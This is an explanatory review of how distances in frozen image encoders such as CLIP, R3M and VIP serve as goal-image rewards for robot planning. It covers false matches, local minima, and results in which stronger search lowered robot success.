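# When distance to a goal image in a frozen encoder rewards the wrong robot outcome: the reported cases

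## How a frozen encoder turns a goal image into a reward

A goal-distance reward is a score that rises as a robot's camera view comes to resemble a goal image, which is a photograph of the finished task supplied by a person. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, processes both the goal image and the current view. The distance between the two lists is used to estimate how much of the task remains. In a simulator, a programmer can look up how far a drawer has slid and compute a reward from that number. In a real kitchen, that number isn't available, so engineers have to install sensors and tune a formula for each new task. Goal images are appealing mainly because they replace that work with one photograph.

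The method assumes that the closer the robot's view is to the goal image, the closer the task is to completion. This is often true, and robots have completed tasks using this reward. But a goal image specifies much more than the task. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) classes image goals as strict, meaning that they pick out a single target point among all possible states. A picture of an open drawer also records the arm's position and the lighting, so a robot can match much of the picture while the drawer is still shut.

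### Encoders, embeddings and freezing

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some encoders produce one embedding for the whole image. Others divide the image into small squares and produce an embedding for each square, and these embeddings are called patch features. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of 14 by 14 squares with 384 numbers per square, or about 75,000 numbers per image. Patch features preserve where things are in the image. The distance between two images' patch features adds up the differences from every square, whether the square shows the object, the arm or bare table.

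An encoder is frozen when its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the robot learns or plans. The robot's experience therefore never corrects the reward. If the encoder gives two views nearly the same embedding at the start, it still does after a million trials. Other networks, such as the one that chooses the robot's actions, can keep learning.

Eight encoders recur in the reported cases, and they differ mainly in what they learned from:

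- ImageNet ResNet is a standard image-recognition network that learned to classify the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection.
- MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, learned from photographs without labels, by pulling the embeddings of matching images together and pushing the rest apart.
- CLIP learned to match pictures with their texts, on 400 million pairs from the internet that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes.
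- SigLIP also learned from pairs of images and texts, but the training formula of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, judges each pair on its own.
- R3M learned from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people at everyday tasks. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained it to place frames close together when they lie close in time, and to capture what the accompanying descriptions mention.
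- VIP learned from the same collection without the descriptions. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, designed its training so that the distance to a clip's last frame shrinks smoothly as the clip plays.
- DINOv2 learned from 142 million curated images without labels or captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used one training objective for whole images and another for patches.
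- V-JEPA 2, from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, on more than a million hours of internet footage.

Only R3M and VIP were trained with an objective that ties distance to elapsed time, and only VIP's objective involves distance to a final frame. The other six encoders were trained for other purposes, so any agreement between goal distance and task progress is a by-product.

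Some studies instead use an encoder trained on images of the same task used to test it. The label "task-trained" marks these cases below. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the most common example, LeWM, whose encoder learns from the task's own frames and then stays fixed during planning. Task-trained cases need separate treatment because their flaws can have different causes. A lack of training on robot scenes, for example, cannot explain a task-trained encoder's failure. In LeWM, one part of the training spreads the embeddings out to stop them all becoming identical. Jang and Ryoo (2026) argue in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* that this fills some directions of the embedding with noise, which then becomes part of the goal distance. That explanation would not apply to CLIP or DINOv2.

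### The formula and its sum

Ma and colleagues give the reward in its standard form. Write φ for the encoder, o for a camera image and g for the goal image. The score of an image is

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences, add them and take the root. The score is zero for a perfect match and negative for everything else. The reward for a single step, from image oₜ to image oₜ₊₁, is the change in score:

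R = S(oₜ₊₁; g) − S(oₜ; g)

A step that shortens the distance to the goal earns a positive reward, and a step that lengthens it earns a negative one. When the rewards are summed over a plan of n steps, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is S(oₙ; g) − S(o₀; g), the starting distance minus the final distance. All candidate plans start from the same image, so their ranking depends only on how far the last image is from the goal.

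Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and compares two four-step plans. Plan A pulls the drawer partly open. Plan B misses the handle, swings wide, and leaves the drawer closed, but the hand ends exactly where the goal image shows it.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, goal distance | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | |
| Plan A, reward | | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 6 |
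| Plan B, goal distance | 10 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 3 | |
| Plan B, reward | | −2 | +1 | +4 | +4 | 7 |

Plan B wins, 7 to 6, because it ends at distance 3 and plan A at distance 4. Its bad start costs it nothing.

The cancellation is exact only when all steps count equally. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, multiplying the second reward by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, plan A overtakes plan B, 5.34 to 5.06. With γ = 0.98, plan B leads again, 6.59 to 5.86. Ma and colleagues split the step reward into the plain score of the new image, multiplied by 1 − γ, and a correction that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The route therefore matters somewhat, because a discounted learner does best by getting close to the goal image early and staying there.

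### A reward for learning and a cost for planning

In reinforcement learning, the robot chooses its actions with a policy, a function from observations to actions, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Ma and colleagues let the robot learn by trial and error in simulation, using the frozen encoder to supply both the reward and the policy's visual input. They also trained policies on recorded demonstrations, weighting each step by an exponential of its reward. Because this method applies each step's reward separately, the cancellation doesn't help, and a step that backs the hand away to get round an obstacle receives a low weight even if the demonstration ends well.

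A planner tries to minimize the same quantity. It proposes many action sequences, predicts the image or embedding each would lead to, and scores each prediction by its goal distance. It then carries out the start of the chosen sequence and plans again from the new view. Most planners propose sequences in one of two ways.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) dates back to *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015). The planner draws action sequences from a bell curve, simulates each, and averages them with weights that fall exponentially with cost (*Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral*, 2025). A temperature setting controls how steeply the weights fall. If the two drawer plans, with costs 3 and 4, were the only candidates, plan B would get 73% of the weight at a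 temperature of 1 and practically all of it at 0.1. Ma and colleagues drew 32 sequences of 12 steps before each action.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) also starts by drawing a batch of sequences from a bell curve, but it then keeps the few with the lowest cost, fits a new bell curve to those, and repeats. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the full procedure, with final goal distance as the cost. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that only this distance decides the ranking in that setting. The standard LeWM planner draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 plans for each decision, and any of them could be one whose end merely looks right.

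Scoring a plan requires a prediction of its outcome. In experiments, a simulator can provide one. Elsewhere, the usual substitute is a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. DINO-WM predicts DINOv2 patch features and minimises the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC, the planning version of V-JEPA 2 that Assran and colleagues later tried on physical arms, adds a predictor trained on under 62 hours of robot video and minimises the sum of absolute differences. Both planners use a frozen encoder and search with CEM. Squaring a distance doesn't change which of two plans is closer to the goal, so CEM keeps the same plans either way, but summing absolute differences can change the order because it gives less weight to a few large mismatches.

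### Three ways for the reward to go wrong

A false match is a state that scores as close to the goal image even though the task is not done, such as when the hand is in position but the drawer is still closed.

A local minimum is a state from which every small move raises the goal distance although the task is not done. For example, a hand pressed against the wrong side of a cupboard door may have to back away before it can make progress, and each step back raises the distance. How much this hinders a planner depends on how far ahead it looks. Because the planner scores only the last image of a plan, a 12-step plan can get past a rise in distance that lasts five steps but not one that lasts thirty.

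A plateau is a region of states where the encoder's distance to the goal image hardly changes, so the reward gives no direction. In a maze, two corridors far from the goal may look about equally different from the goal image. Small accidental differences then determine which corridor gets the higher reward, and they can favor the farther one as easily as the nearer one.

Many tasks require the scene to look less like the goal image for a while, so a temporary rise in goal distance is not by itself a fault.

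### Ranking tests and closed-loop tests

Evidence about these failures comes from two kinds of experiment. One is a ranking test, which uses recorded images and moves no robot. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take a recorded state and two of its neighbours, one of them truly nearer the goal, and check whether the nearer one also has the smaller goal distance. The share of correct answers is 1 if the distance always ranks the pair correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. In a simpler variant, they compare the next frame of a recording with the previous one. Ma and colleagues similarly count the "bumps" in a recorded video, which are the steps at which the goal distance rises.

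Ranking tests isolate the reward because they involve no planner or world model, but they can miss important states. In demonstrations, the hand does grasp the handle, so a test on demonstrations may never include a closed drawer with the hand in place, the kind of state that a search over thousands of plans can find. An average over all pairs can also hide errors on the pairs that matter. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block, Sakib and colleagues found that the task-trained LeWM encoder ranked 74% of pairs correctly six moves from the goal, but the planner solved only 5% of goals 150 steps away.

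In a closed-loop test, a planner or a learned policy acts on the reward and the experimenter counts completed tasks. This measures what users care about, but a failure can have several causes. Jang and Ryoo name three for planners: the embedding may lack information that the task needs, the world model may predict badly, or the distance may not capture closeness to the goal. The planner's search may also miss good actions. With a learned policy, training may stall even when the reward is sound. If the policy's only view of the scene comes from the same frozen encoder, a poor embedding can degrade both the reward and the policy's input.

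Errors in the world model's predictions can cause many failures. On six simulated object tasks, Sakib and colleagues tested a learned cost function that scores progress with the object directly. The planner solved 68% of episodes when it tried out each candidate in an exact copy of the simulator, but almost none when a learned world model made the predictions. A study that reported only the second result could easily have blamed the cost function. Planning in an exact simulator, as Ma and colleagues also did, rules out prediction errors. When that isn't possible, it helps to record the distance between the real final view and the goal image in the encoder. If a failed trial ends with a very small distance, this suggests a false match. If the distance is large, the world model, the search or the reward could be at fault.

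Success on a task can also be misleading, because the distance may not work as a reward on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the robot could reach within 25 steps, and the robot can succeed at these even if the distance is reliable only near the goal. If the task is to move the arm to a position, the robot can succeed even if the distance tracks only the arm.

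## Retrieving the frame most similar to the goal: the ZeST tests of 2022

A simple way to check a goal-distance reward is to find which of many recorded frames are closest to a goal picture and see whether they show the task done. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, ran this check on three frozen encoders. They called their method ZeST, for zero-shot task specification. "Zero-shot" means that the encoders got no training on the robot's tasks. To photograph the robot's own kitchen with the microwave open, someone usually has to open the microwave first, so the researchers wanted to know whether a picture from the internet, a sketch or a sentence could replace that photo.

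The ZeST tests also gave an early measurement of how often a false match ranks first. They used an ImageNet ResNet, MoCo and CLIP as encoders, none of which had been trained on video.

### Frames from a simulated kitchen

The recordings came from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with one robot arm. The five tasks were turning on a top burner knob, turning on a bottom burner knob, and opening a microwave, a hinged door or a sliding door. The result tables have six columns, apparently because they separate a left and a right hinged door. Cui and colleagues ran expert policies and added noise of varying strength to the actions, which produced failures as well as successes. They specified each goal in four ways: an image from the same simulated kitchen, internet images, hand drawings, and text, which only CLIP can process.

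The tests used two kinds of dataset. A one-task dataset holds attempts at a single task, so the encoder has to distinguish finished attempts from unfinished ones. The mixed dataset pools the attempts at all tasks, so the encoder must also distinguish, for example, an open microwave from an open cupboard. In the one-task datasets, picking a frame at random would succeed 11.4% of the time on average, because that is the average share of frames that showed the task done. The share ranged from 4.9% for one of the knobs to 33.4% for the sliding door.

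### Two measures that can disagree

Top-N success rate is the share of the N highest-scoring frames that show the completed task. Cui and colleagues used N = 25 and required N to be no larger than the number of such frames in the dataset, so a perfect encoder would reach 100%. Every wrong frame in the top 25 therefore outranked at least one correct frame.

The second measure, dataset total variation, covers the whole dataset. Write D for the dataset, |D| for its number of frames, μ for the number of finished frames, and s(x) for the score of frame x. Let I(x) be 1 if the frame shows the task done and 0 otherwise. Then

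DTV = (1/|D|) · Σ | I(x)/μ − s(x)/Σs |

where both sums run over all frames. The ideal encoder would split its total score equally among the finished frames and give the rest nothing. DTV is the average deviation from that ideal, so lower is better.

Suppose a dataset has five frames of a microwave, and the door is open in the first two. The ideal shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Two invented encoders give these scores, which already sum to 1:

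| | Frame 1, open | Frame 2, open | Frame 3, shut | Frame 4, shut | Frame 5, shut | Top-2 success | DTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 100% | 0.216 |
| Encoder B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.200 |

For encoder A, the five deviations are 0.26, 0.28, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.216. Encoder B does slightly better on DTV because half of its total score falls on open doors, against 46% for A. But its highest-scoring frame, frame 3, shows a shut door, and a robot rewarded by encoder B would aim for that frame. The top-N rate is therefore more informative than DTV about false matches.

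### How many of the top frames were wrong

The table gives the average top-25 success rates and, in brackets, the share of false matches, which is the remainder.

| Goal given as | Encoder | One-task data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene image | ResNet | 77.7% (22.3%) | 35.3% (64.7%) |
| | MoCo | 86.8% (13.2%) | 33.3% (66.7%) |
| | CLIP | 90.8% (9.2%) | 77.3% (22.7%) |
| Internet images | ResNet | 29.9% (70.1%) | 1.0% (99.0%) |
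| | MoCo | 43.3% (56.7%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| | CLIP | 60.7% (39.3%) | 37.0% (63.0%) |
| Drawings | ResNet | 24.8% (75.2%) | 19.7% (80.3%) |
| | MoCo | 29.3% (70.7%) | 10.7% (89.3%) |
| | CLIP | 41.9% (58.1%) | 16.7% (83.3%) |
| Text | CLIP | 9.8% (90.2%) | 0.0% (100%) |

The best-known result from the study is that CLIP did nearly 14 times better than random choice on the mixed data with internet images. CLIP's success rate there was 37%, so random choice must have succeeded about 2.6% of the time. The gain is large because finished frames are rare in the mixed data. Still, 63% of the frames CLIP ranked highest, or about 16 of 25, did not show the task done. The 14-fold gain matters to someone searching an archive for a usable frame, but the 63% matters more when a robot will treat the top-scoring frame as success.

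The column headings are inferred, because Cui and colleagues don't spell out the abbreviations in their result tables. "DD" stands for the mixed dataset elsewhere in the paper, and the implied random rate fits that reading, since pooling five or six tasks would reduce the share of finished frames from 11.4% to roughly 2%. Two further tables, whose labels differ in one unexplained letter, report a harder variant. In that variant, CLIP's success rate with same-scene images was only 17.5% on one-task data and 15.1% on mixed data.

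Some encoders did worse than chance. With internet images of an open sliding door as the goal, only 1% of MoCo's top 25 frames showed the door open, compared with 33.4% of all frames in that dataset. Even with a goal image from the same kitchen, ResNet reached only 3% on one of the knobs, against 10.9% for random picking. A noisy but unbiased score would do about as well as random picking, so something in the wrong frames must have systematically raised their similarity to the goal in these cases.

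Results varied widely between tasks. CLIP's 37% is the mean of 100% for the left door, 64% for the microwave, 54% for the sliding door, 4% for one knob, and zero for the other knob and the right door, so a different choice of tasks could have changed it substantially. Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost alike, so a top 25 probably contains runs of near-duplicates that are either all correct or all incorrect. The 37% is therefore based on far fewer independent observations than frames.

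### What the comparisons say about causes

A mismatch in style between internet photographs and a simulated kitchen explains some of the false matches. On one-task data, replacing same-scene goal images with internet images raised CLIP's share of false matches from 9% to 39%, with the same recordings and encoder. The mismatch can't explain the original 9%, since those goal images came from the same kitchen. Mixing the tasks raised the share from 9% to 23%. That increase could come from confusion between appliances or from the larger number of wrong frames that could rank in the top 25.

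The choice of encoder also mattered, but none was best in every test. Cui and colleagues repeated the test on Something-Something V2, a set of short hand-held videos of people, using clips of someone opening something. With frames from other real clips as goals, ResNet and MoCo each reached about 90% on one-task data, and CLIP reached 47%. On mixed data, ResNet reached 49%, MoCo 55% and CLIP 6%. In the kitchen results in the table above, CLIP beat ResNet and MoCo with both same-scene and internet images, except that MoCo beat it with both kinds of goal in the harder variant on one-task data.

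The success rates do not show what the wrong frames looked like, since an arm in the right place beside a shut door and a door slightly ajar would both count as false matches. Cui and colleagues report that the scores were sensitive to the robot arm covering the object, and that users often had to remove the arm from the camera's view. They also limit the method to tasks in which the object's appearance changes visibly. This excludes many tasks people want robots to do that depend on the object's position, such as pushing a block to a marked spot.

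### Delta features: comparing changes instead of images

The kitchen results above use a modified score. The plain version, which Cui and colleagues call raw features, compares the current frame with the goal picture. For the modified version, called delta features, the user supplies one picture of the microwave shut and one of it open. The program subtracts the embedding of the first picture from that of the second to get the desired change, and the embedding of the robot's starting frame from that of its current frame to get the change so far. The score is the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

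Subtraction removes whatever is the same in both pictures. A simplified embedding might have three numbers, one each for the background, the door and the arm. The starting frame is (10, 0, 0), and the goal image, with the door open and the hand on the handle, is (10, 2, 3). One robot frame shows the door open and the arm withdrawn, (10, 2, 0). Another shows the door shut and the hand where the handle would be if the door were open, (10, 0, 3).

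| Frame | Raw cosine with goal | Delta cosine with goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (10, 0, 0) | 0.94 | undefined |
| Door open, arm withdrawn, (10, 2, 0) | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Door shut, arm in place, (10, 0, 3) | 0.98 | 0.83 |

With raw features, the large background number pushes all three scores close to 1. Delta features cancel it and spread the scores out. The false match still scores highest, because both the arm and the door move between start and goal, and subtraction keeps both changes without separating the one the task required. An internet picture without a robot avoids this problem, since the desired change then contains no arm. The undefined entry reflects another weakness, that a cosine ignores the size of a change. Near the start, a flicker in the lighting can therefore determine the score.

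Real embeddings do not represent the door and the arm with separate numbers, so the cancellation is only approximate. Röfer, Shekarriz and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Cleanly-DINO*, which used DINOv2 patch features for cleaning tasks. Each patch's embedding also reflects changes in the patches around it. They scored every patch by its position between an average "dirty" and an average "clean" embedding, which is a local version of the start-to-goal idea. A clean patch scored as cleaner than a dirty one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training a small extra layer and filtering out badly aligned patches raised this to about 77%, but the gain was smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates.

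In the kitchen, delta features with cosine similarity gave the lowest dataset total variation for image goals, averaged over the three encoders. For text goals, delta features with straight-line distance gave the lowest. Cui and colleagues made this comparison using only total variation, then used delta features for the top-25 tests. It is therefore unknown how many false matches the subtraction removed from the top of the ranking. As encoders A and B illustrate, lower total variation does not guarantee better matches there.

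Later work supports specifying a change, with some qualifications. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023), Myers, He and colleagues trained a robot to follow instructions by matching each instruction to the change between a start image and a goal image. A variant that used the goal image alone failed almost completely. However, they had fine-tuned CLIP on robot data, and their policy imitated demonstrations instead of following a reward. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues specified the change to CLIP in text, by describing a neutral state ("a humanoid robot") and a goal ("a humanoid robot kneeling"). They then removed part of whatever in the image embedding lay off the line between the embeddings of the two descriptions. Removing some of it usually matched human labels better than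 removing all or none, which suggests that the direction of change alone leaves out something useful.

Another approach is to state which part of the image is irrelevant. In the prompts in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, receives one image from before the task and one from after. It must then judge a third image and is told to "ignore the robot-arm position".

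### An imperfect score can still improve a policy

Cui and colleagues also used the score as a reward in offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They used the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a network that predicts the next action from past states and actions and a desired total reward. It learns in training which actions went with high and low totals, so the operator can later ask for a high one. They compared it with behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions without regard to reward.

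With internet images as goals, the Decision Transformer reached 90.8% of the expert's return. Behaviour cloning reached 80.7%, about the same as the recordings' own average of 81.2%. The score helped close about half the gap to the expert, even though internet images had produced many false matches in the retrieval test. This is plausible because the reward only had to separate better recordings from worse ones, and errors on single frames partly average out over a whole recording. The evidence is limited because Cui and colleagues report the result for goal images chosen for their high similarity. They also include no Decision Transformer trained on the true reward or on a meaningless one, so some of the gain could come from the network itself.

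Like other ranking tests, the retrieval test did not search for wrong frames with high scores. It ranked only the frames that noisy experts had produced. Offline learning doesn't search much either, because the policy mostly repeats recorded behaviour. In a smaller experiment that did let policies explore, Cui and colleagues trained a separate reward network on recordings ranked by their similarity scores, then trained new policies on that network's reward. These policies beat behaviour cloning on two of five tasks. Cui and colleagues do not say whether the other three failed because the policies had found false matches. A year later, Rocamonde and colleagues still listed the robustness of such rewards under optimisation pressure as a question for future work. In another simulated kitchen experiment, stronger search made the results worse.

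## A simulated kitchen where stronger search made results worse

In the paper that introduced VIP, Ma and colleagues used the same simulated kitchen as Cui and colleagues, but they let a planner and a learning policy act on the reward instead of ranking recorded frames. It was the first broad closed-loop test of frozen encoders as goal-distance rewards. The scores date from 2022 and describe the encoders of that time. The more interesting result is that when the planner could try more candidate plans, success rose with VIP and often fell with the other encoders.

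### Training a distance to act like time remaining

VIP stands for value-implicit pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total future reward that a good policy can collect from there. Ma and colleagues treat every clip of human video as a successful attempt to reach its last frame, with a reward of −1 for each step before that frame. The value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left, with later steps counting slightly less. The videos don't record the person's muscle commands, so they can't directly train a policy. Ma and colleagues instead use Fenchel duality, a result from optimisation theory, to search for a value function rather than a policy, and the actions drop out of the formula.

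VIP has no separate value network. The embedding distance itself plays that role. Write dₖ for the distance between frame k and the last frame, and γ for the discount factor, which is 0.98. A distance that behaves like time remaining should satisfy

dₖ = 1 + γ · dₖ₊₁

because frame k is one step further from the end than the frame after it. Training minimises

(1 − γ) · d₀ + log( mean of exp(1 + γ · dₖ₊₁ − dₖ) )

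where the mean runs over pairs of neighbouring frames. (The loss printed in the paper has the signs of the two distances in the exponent swapped, but the paper's pseudocode has them as here.) The first term pulls the opening frame of a clip towards the last one. The second pushes each frame further from the goal than its successor. A pair that obeys the rule contributes exp(0) = 1 to the mean. If the distance rises from 5 to 7 between two frames, the exponent is 1 + 6.86 − 5 = 2.86 and the pair contributes about 17, so the steps that seem to go backwards dominate the training. Any stretch of a clip can serve as a clip, which means that almost every frame is sometimes the opening frame. Jayaraman (2023), in *Vision-Language Representations for Robotics*, a talk by one of VIP's co-authors, sums up the two terms as pulling frames together and pushing them apart.

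Even a perfectly trained VIP distance would grow more slowly far from the goal. By the rule above, a frame 10 steps from the end has distance 9.1, a frame 50 steps away 31.8, and a frame 100 steps away 43.4, and no frame's distance can exceed 50. One step of progress changes the distance by almost 1 near the goal but by only about 0.13 at 100 steps, so an accidental change in the picture can more easily outweigh it there.

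Ma and colleagues also prove that the distance falls at every step of a shortest path to the goal if it exactly equals the ideal value and actions have predictable effects. The proof does not cover states off that path, and a planner that tries random action sequences spends most of its time in them. The training videos probably don't help much with those states either, since people opening a microwave rarely hold a hand in the air beside it.

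R3M is a close comparison for VIP because both were trained on the same clips (about 72,000), with the same network design and settings. Nair and colleagues built R3M to supply visual input for a robot imitating demonstrations, not to score progress. Its time-contrastive training takes three frames of a clip in order and teaches the encoder to place the first closer to the second than to the third or to a frame from another video. The idea goes back to *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017), which pulled together two camera views of the same moment and pushed apart similar-looking frames from neighbouring moments.

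Comparisons of this kind set the order of the distances but not the spacing between them. Goal distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0 along four frames are in the right order, and so are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0. In the second case the first three frames are nearly tied, and a shadow that changed a distance by 0.2 or more could reverse any two of them. Ma and colleagues trained a network with each objective on 100 demonstrations of opening the kitchen's sliding door. On a demonstration that neither network had seen, the time-contrastive distance had many local minima, while the VIP distance fell smoothly. Both networks were trained on the task itself, so this result compares the objectives but provides little evidence of how well either carries over from human video to a robot.

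### Twelve tasks and an exact simulator

The twelve tasks, which Ma and colleagues list in a workshop version of the paper, were opening and closing a left door, a right door, a sliding door and a microwave, and turning a knob and a light on and off. Each task ran with three camera views and three random seeds per view, for 108 runs per encoder and difficulty level. In the easy setting, the arm started from its position at the 20th frame of a demonstration, usually close to the object, and had 50 steps. In the hard setting, it started above the edge of the stove for every task and had 100 steps. The goal image was the last frame of the demonstration.

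Before each action, the MPPI planner ran 32 candidate sequences of 12 steps in the simulator itself, which ruled out prediction errors. The five encoders (VIP, R3M, CLIP, MoCo and an ImageNet ResNet) were all 50-layer ResNets, so differences in architecture can't explain the results either.

VIP solved about 30% of the runs, which seems to be the figure for the easy starts. The other encoders did substantially worse, and the best of them were R3M and the ImageNet ResNet. From the hard starts, only VIP made more than trivial progress. The rates are cumulative, which apparently means that a run counted as solved if the arm completed the task at any moment, even if the arm later undid it.

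Ma and colleagues ran further comparisons that help explain VIP's lead. They tested a MoCo and a masked autoencoder (a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images), both trained on Ego4D. Both did poorly as rewards, so the human video alone wasn't enough. They also trained an encoder with dₖ = 1 + γ · dₖ₊₁ as its only target, leaving out the pull between the opening and last frames. This encoder beat all the older ones from the easy starts but fell far behind VIP from the hard starts, where the arm has a long way to go.

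R3M's embeddings contain useful information, despite its weakness as a source of goal distances. When policies imitated demonstrations on twelve tasks from three simulators, those with R3M as their visual input succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for VIP and between 41% and 45% for CLIP, MoCo and the ResNet. A policy can learn which of an embedding's numbers matter for its task and ignore the others, whereas a goal distance adds up the differences in all of them.

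### What happened when the planner tried more plans

Ma and colleagues then repeated the planning test with VIP, R3M and the ResNet while raising the number of sequences above 32. VIP improved steadily and reached 44%, while R3M and the ResNet often did worse than before. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a reward without advancing the task it stands for. They think the weaker encoders' rewards have many local minima unrelated to task progress, which a stronger optimiser finds more easily.

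Sampling more candidates makes the planner more likely to find a state with a small goal distance, whether or not that state is useful. Suppose one in a hundred random 12-step sequences ends in a misleading view that scores better than every sequence that makes real progress. The probability that a batch contains at least one such sequence is 28% for 32 sequences, 72% for 128 and 92% for 256. A larger search is therefore more likely to make the planner act on a misleading view. If the best-scoring views do show progress, a larger search is more likely to help the robot. Whether success rises or falls with more search is therefore evidence about the best-scoring states.

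This evidence is unusually easy to interpret because only the number of sequences changed across the scaling test, while the encoder, goal image and simulator stayed the same. With a learned world model, worse results could also have come from the stronger search finding plans whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration in the same simulator, seen by the same camera, so the finished demonstration has a goal distance of exactly zero with every encoder, and no wrong state can score lower. A planner that could search the whole task would in principle succeed even with a poor encoder, unless some wrong scene had an identical embedding. But this planner searched only 12 steps ahead in runs of 50 or 100 steps. The damaging errors must have been among intermediate views that the encoder placed closer to the goal image than the first stages of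 real progress. That fits the explanation by local minima, at least in outline. In the retrieval tests with internet images, by contrast, wrong frames could outrank every correct one.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. With 108 runs, VIP's gain from 30% to 44% amounts to about 15 runs, and runs with the same task and camera are not independent. The other encoders also started lower, so they had less room to fall. One exception to the pattern was the masked autoencoder trained on Ego4D, which improved with more search, as VIP did, but stayed far below VIP throughout.

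A later test of the same kind gives only weak support. *LIV* (2023), which extends VIP's training to language, uses written instructions as goals for robot tasks in MetaWorld, another simulator. When the planner ran three rounds of search instead of one, CLIP's score fell from 18.2% to 14.7%, R3M's stayed at about 18%, and LIV's rose from 29.7% to 34%. These changes are all smaller than the uncertainties in the one-round scores, which range from 4 to 8 points. The planner also relied on a learned video-prediction model, so wrong predictions could explain part of CLIP's drop.

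### What the pose errors add

A success rate doesn't show where the arm went, so in an appendix Ma and colleagues tracked how far the robot and the objects each were, after every step, from their poses in the goal image. With VIP, both errors fell across a range of tasks and cameras, but with several of the other encoders the robot's pose error rose on average.

This matters because the most familiar story about goal images predicts the opposite. If the planner had put the arm where the goal image shows it and left the door shut, the robot's pose error would have fallen close to zero and the object's would have stayed high. The candidate explanations differ in what they predict:

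| Explanation | Robot pose error | Object pose error | Success with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm matched, object neglected | Falls | Stays high | Stays low or falls |
| Arm stops at a barrier on the right route | Falls, then stalls | Stays high | Rises if the barrier is short |
| Goal distance shrinks as the arm moves away from its goal pose | Rises | Stays high or rises | Falls |
| Plateau, with the arm drifting | Rises from a close start | Stays high | Changes little |

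Only the third explanation fits both a rising pose error and a success rate that falls with more search. It applies to R3M or the ResNet if either was among the encoders with rising errors, but Ma and colleagues mention only "several baselines" without naming them.

Getting stuck in a local minimum doesn't fully explain why the arm ended up further from its target pose than it started, since many local minima could lie on the way to the goal. If the encoder's distance to the goal image shrank as the arm moved away, the reward favored the wrong direction along a whole stretch of the route, not just at its end. If that distance barely changed, the arm may simply have drifted, and "local minimum" would be the wrong name for the problem. Recording the distance to the goal image alongside the pose errors would separate these two cases, but Ma and colleagues report the pose errors without it.

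The pose errors are averages, so a few runs in which the arm swung far away could raise the mean even if the arm matched its goal pose in many others. The data therefore don't show that neglected objects were rare. If "pose" refers to joint angles, the error can also rise while the image gets closer to the goal image, because an arm with seven joints can put its hand in the same place in many ways. Some tasks may also require the arm to move away from its final pose for a while. But the pose errors do show that, for at least one encoder that did badly, a matched arm and an untouched object were not the typical outcome.

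*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) maps the reward directly in a simple environment by rendering the view for every legal position of a ball and computing each view's distance to a fixed goal image. Such a map shows local minima and plateaus without any planner. A kitchen with a seven-jointed arm has far too many states for a complete map, but one could map the reward for hand positions around a single closed door.

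### Learning by trial and error

Ma and colleagues suspected that some failures came from the planner, which plans only 12 steps ahead and does not learn from one attempt to the next. They therefore also trained policies with natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500,000 simulator steps from the easy starts and a million from the hard ones. Each encoder supplied both the reward and the policy's visual input. VIP reached a 40% success rate overall, well ahead of the other encoders. The rates for all the encoders are generous, because the experimenters ran 50 test attempts per configuration after every 10,000 training steps and reported the highest rate from any of these tests instead of the final one.

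A control experiment kept VIP as the visual input but replaced its reward with a sparse one, which correctly signals whether the task is done. Those policies solved no tasks. Policies that received the simulator's exact state instead of images also made no progress with the sparse reward. The sparse reward is never wrong, but a policy that never opens the microwave by accident never receives it. VIP's reward was often wrong but far more useful, because it gave the policy some guidance from the start.

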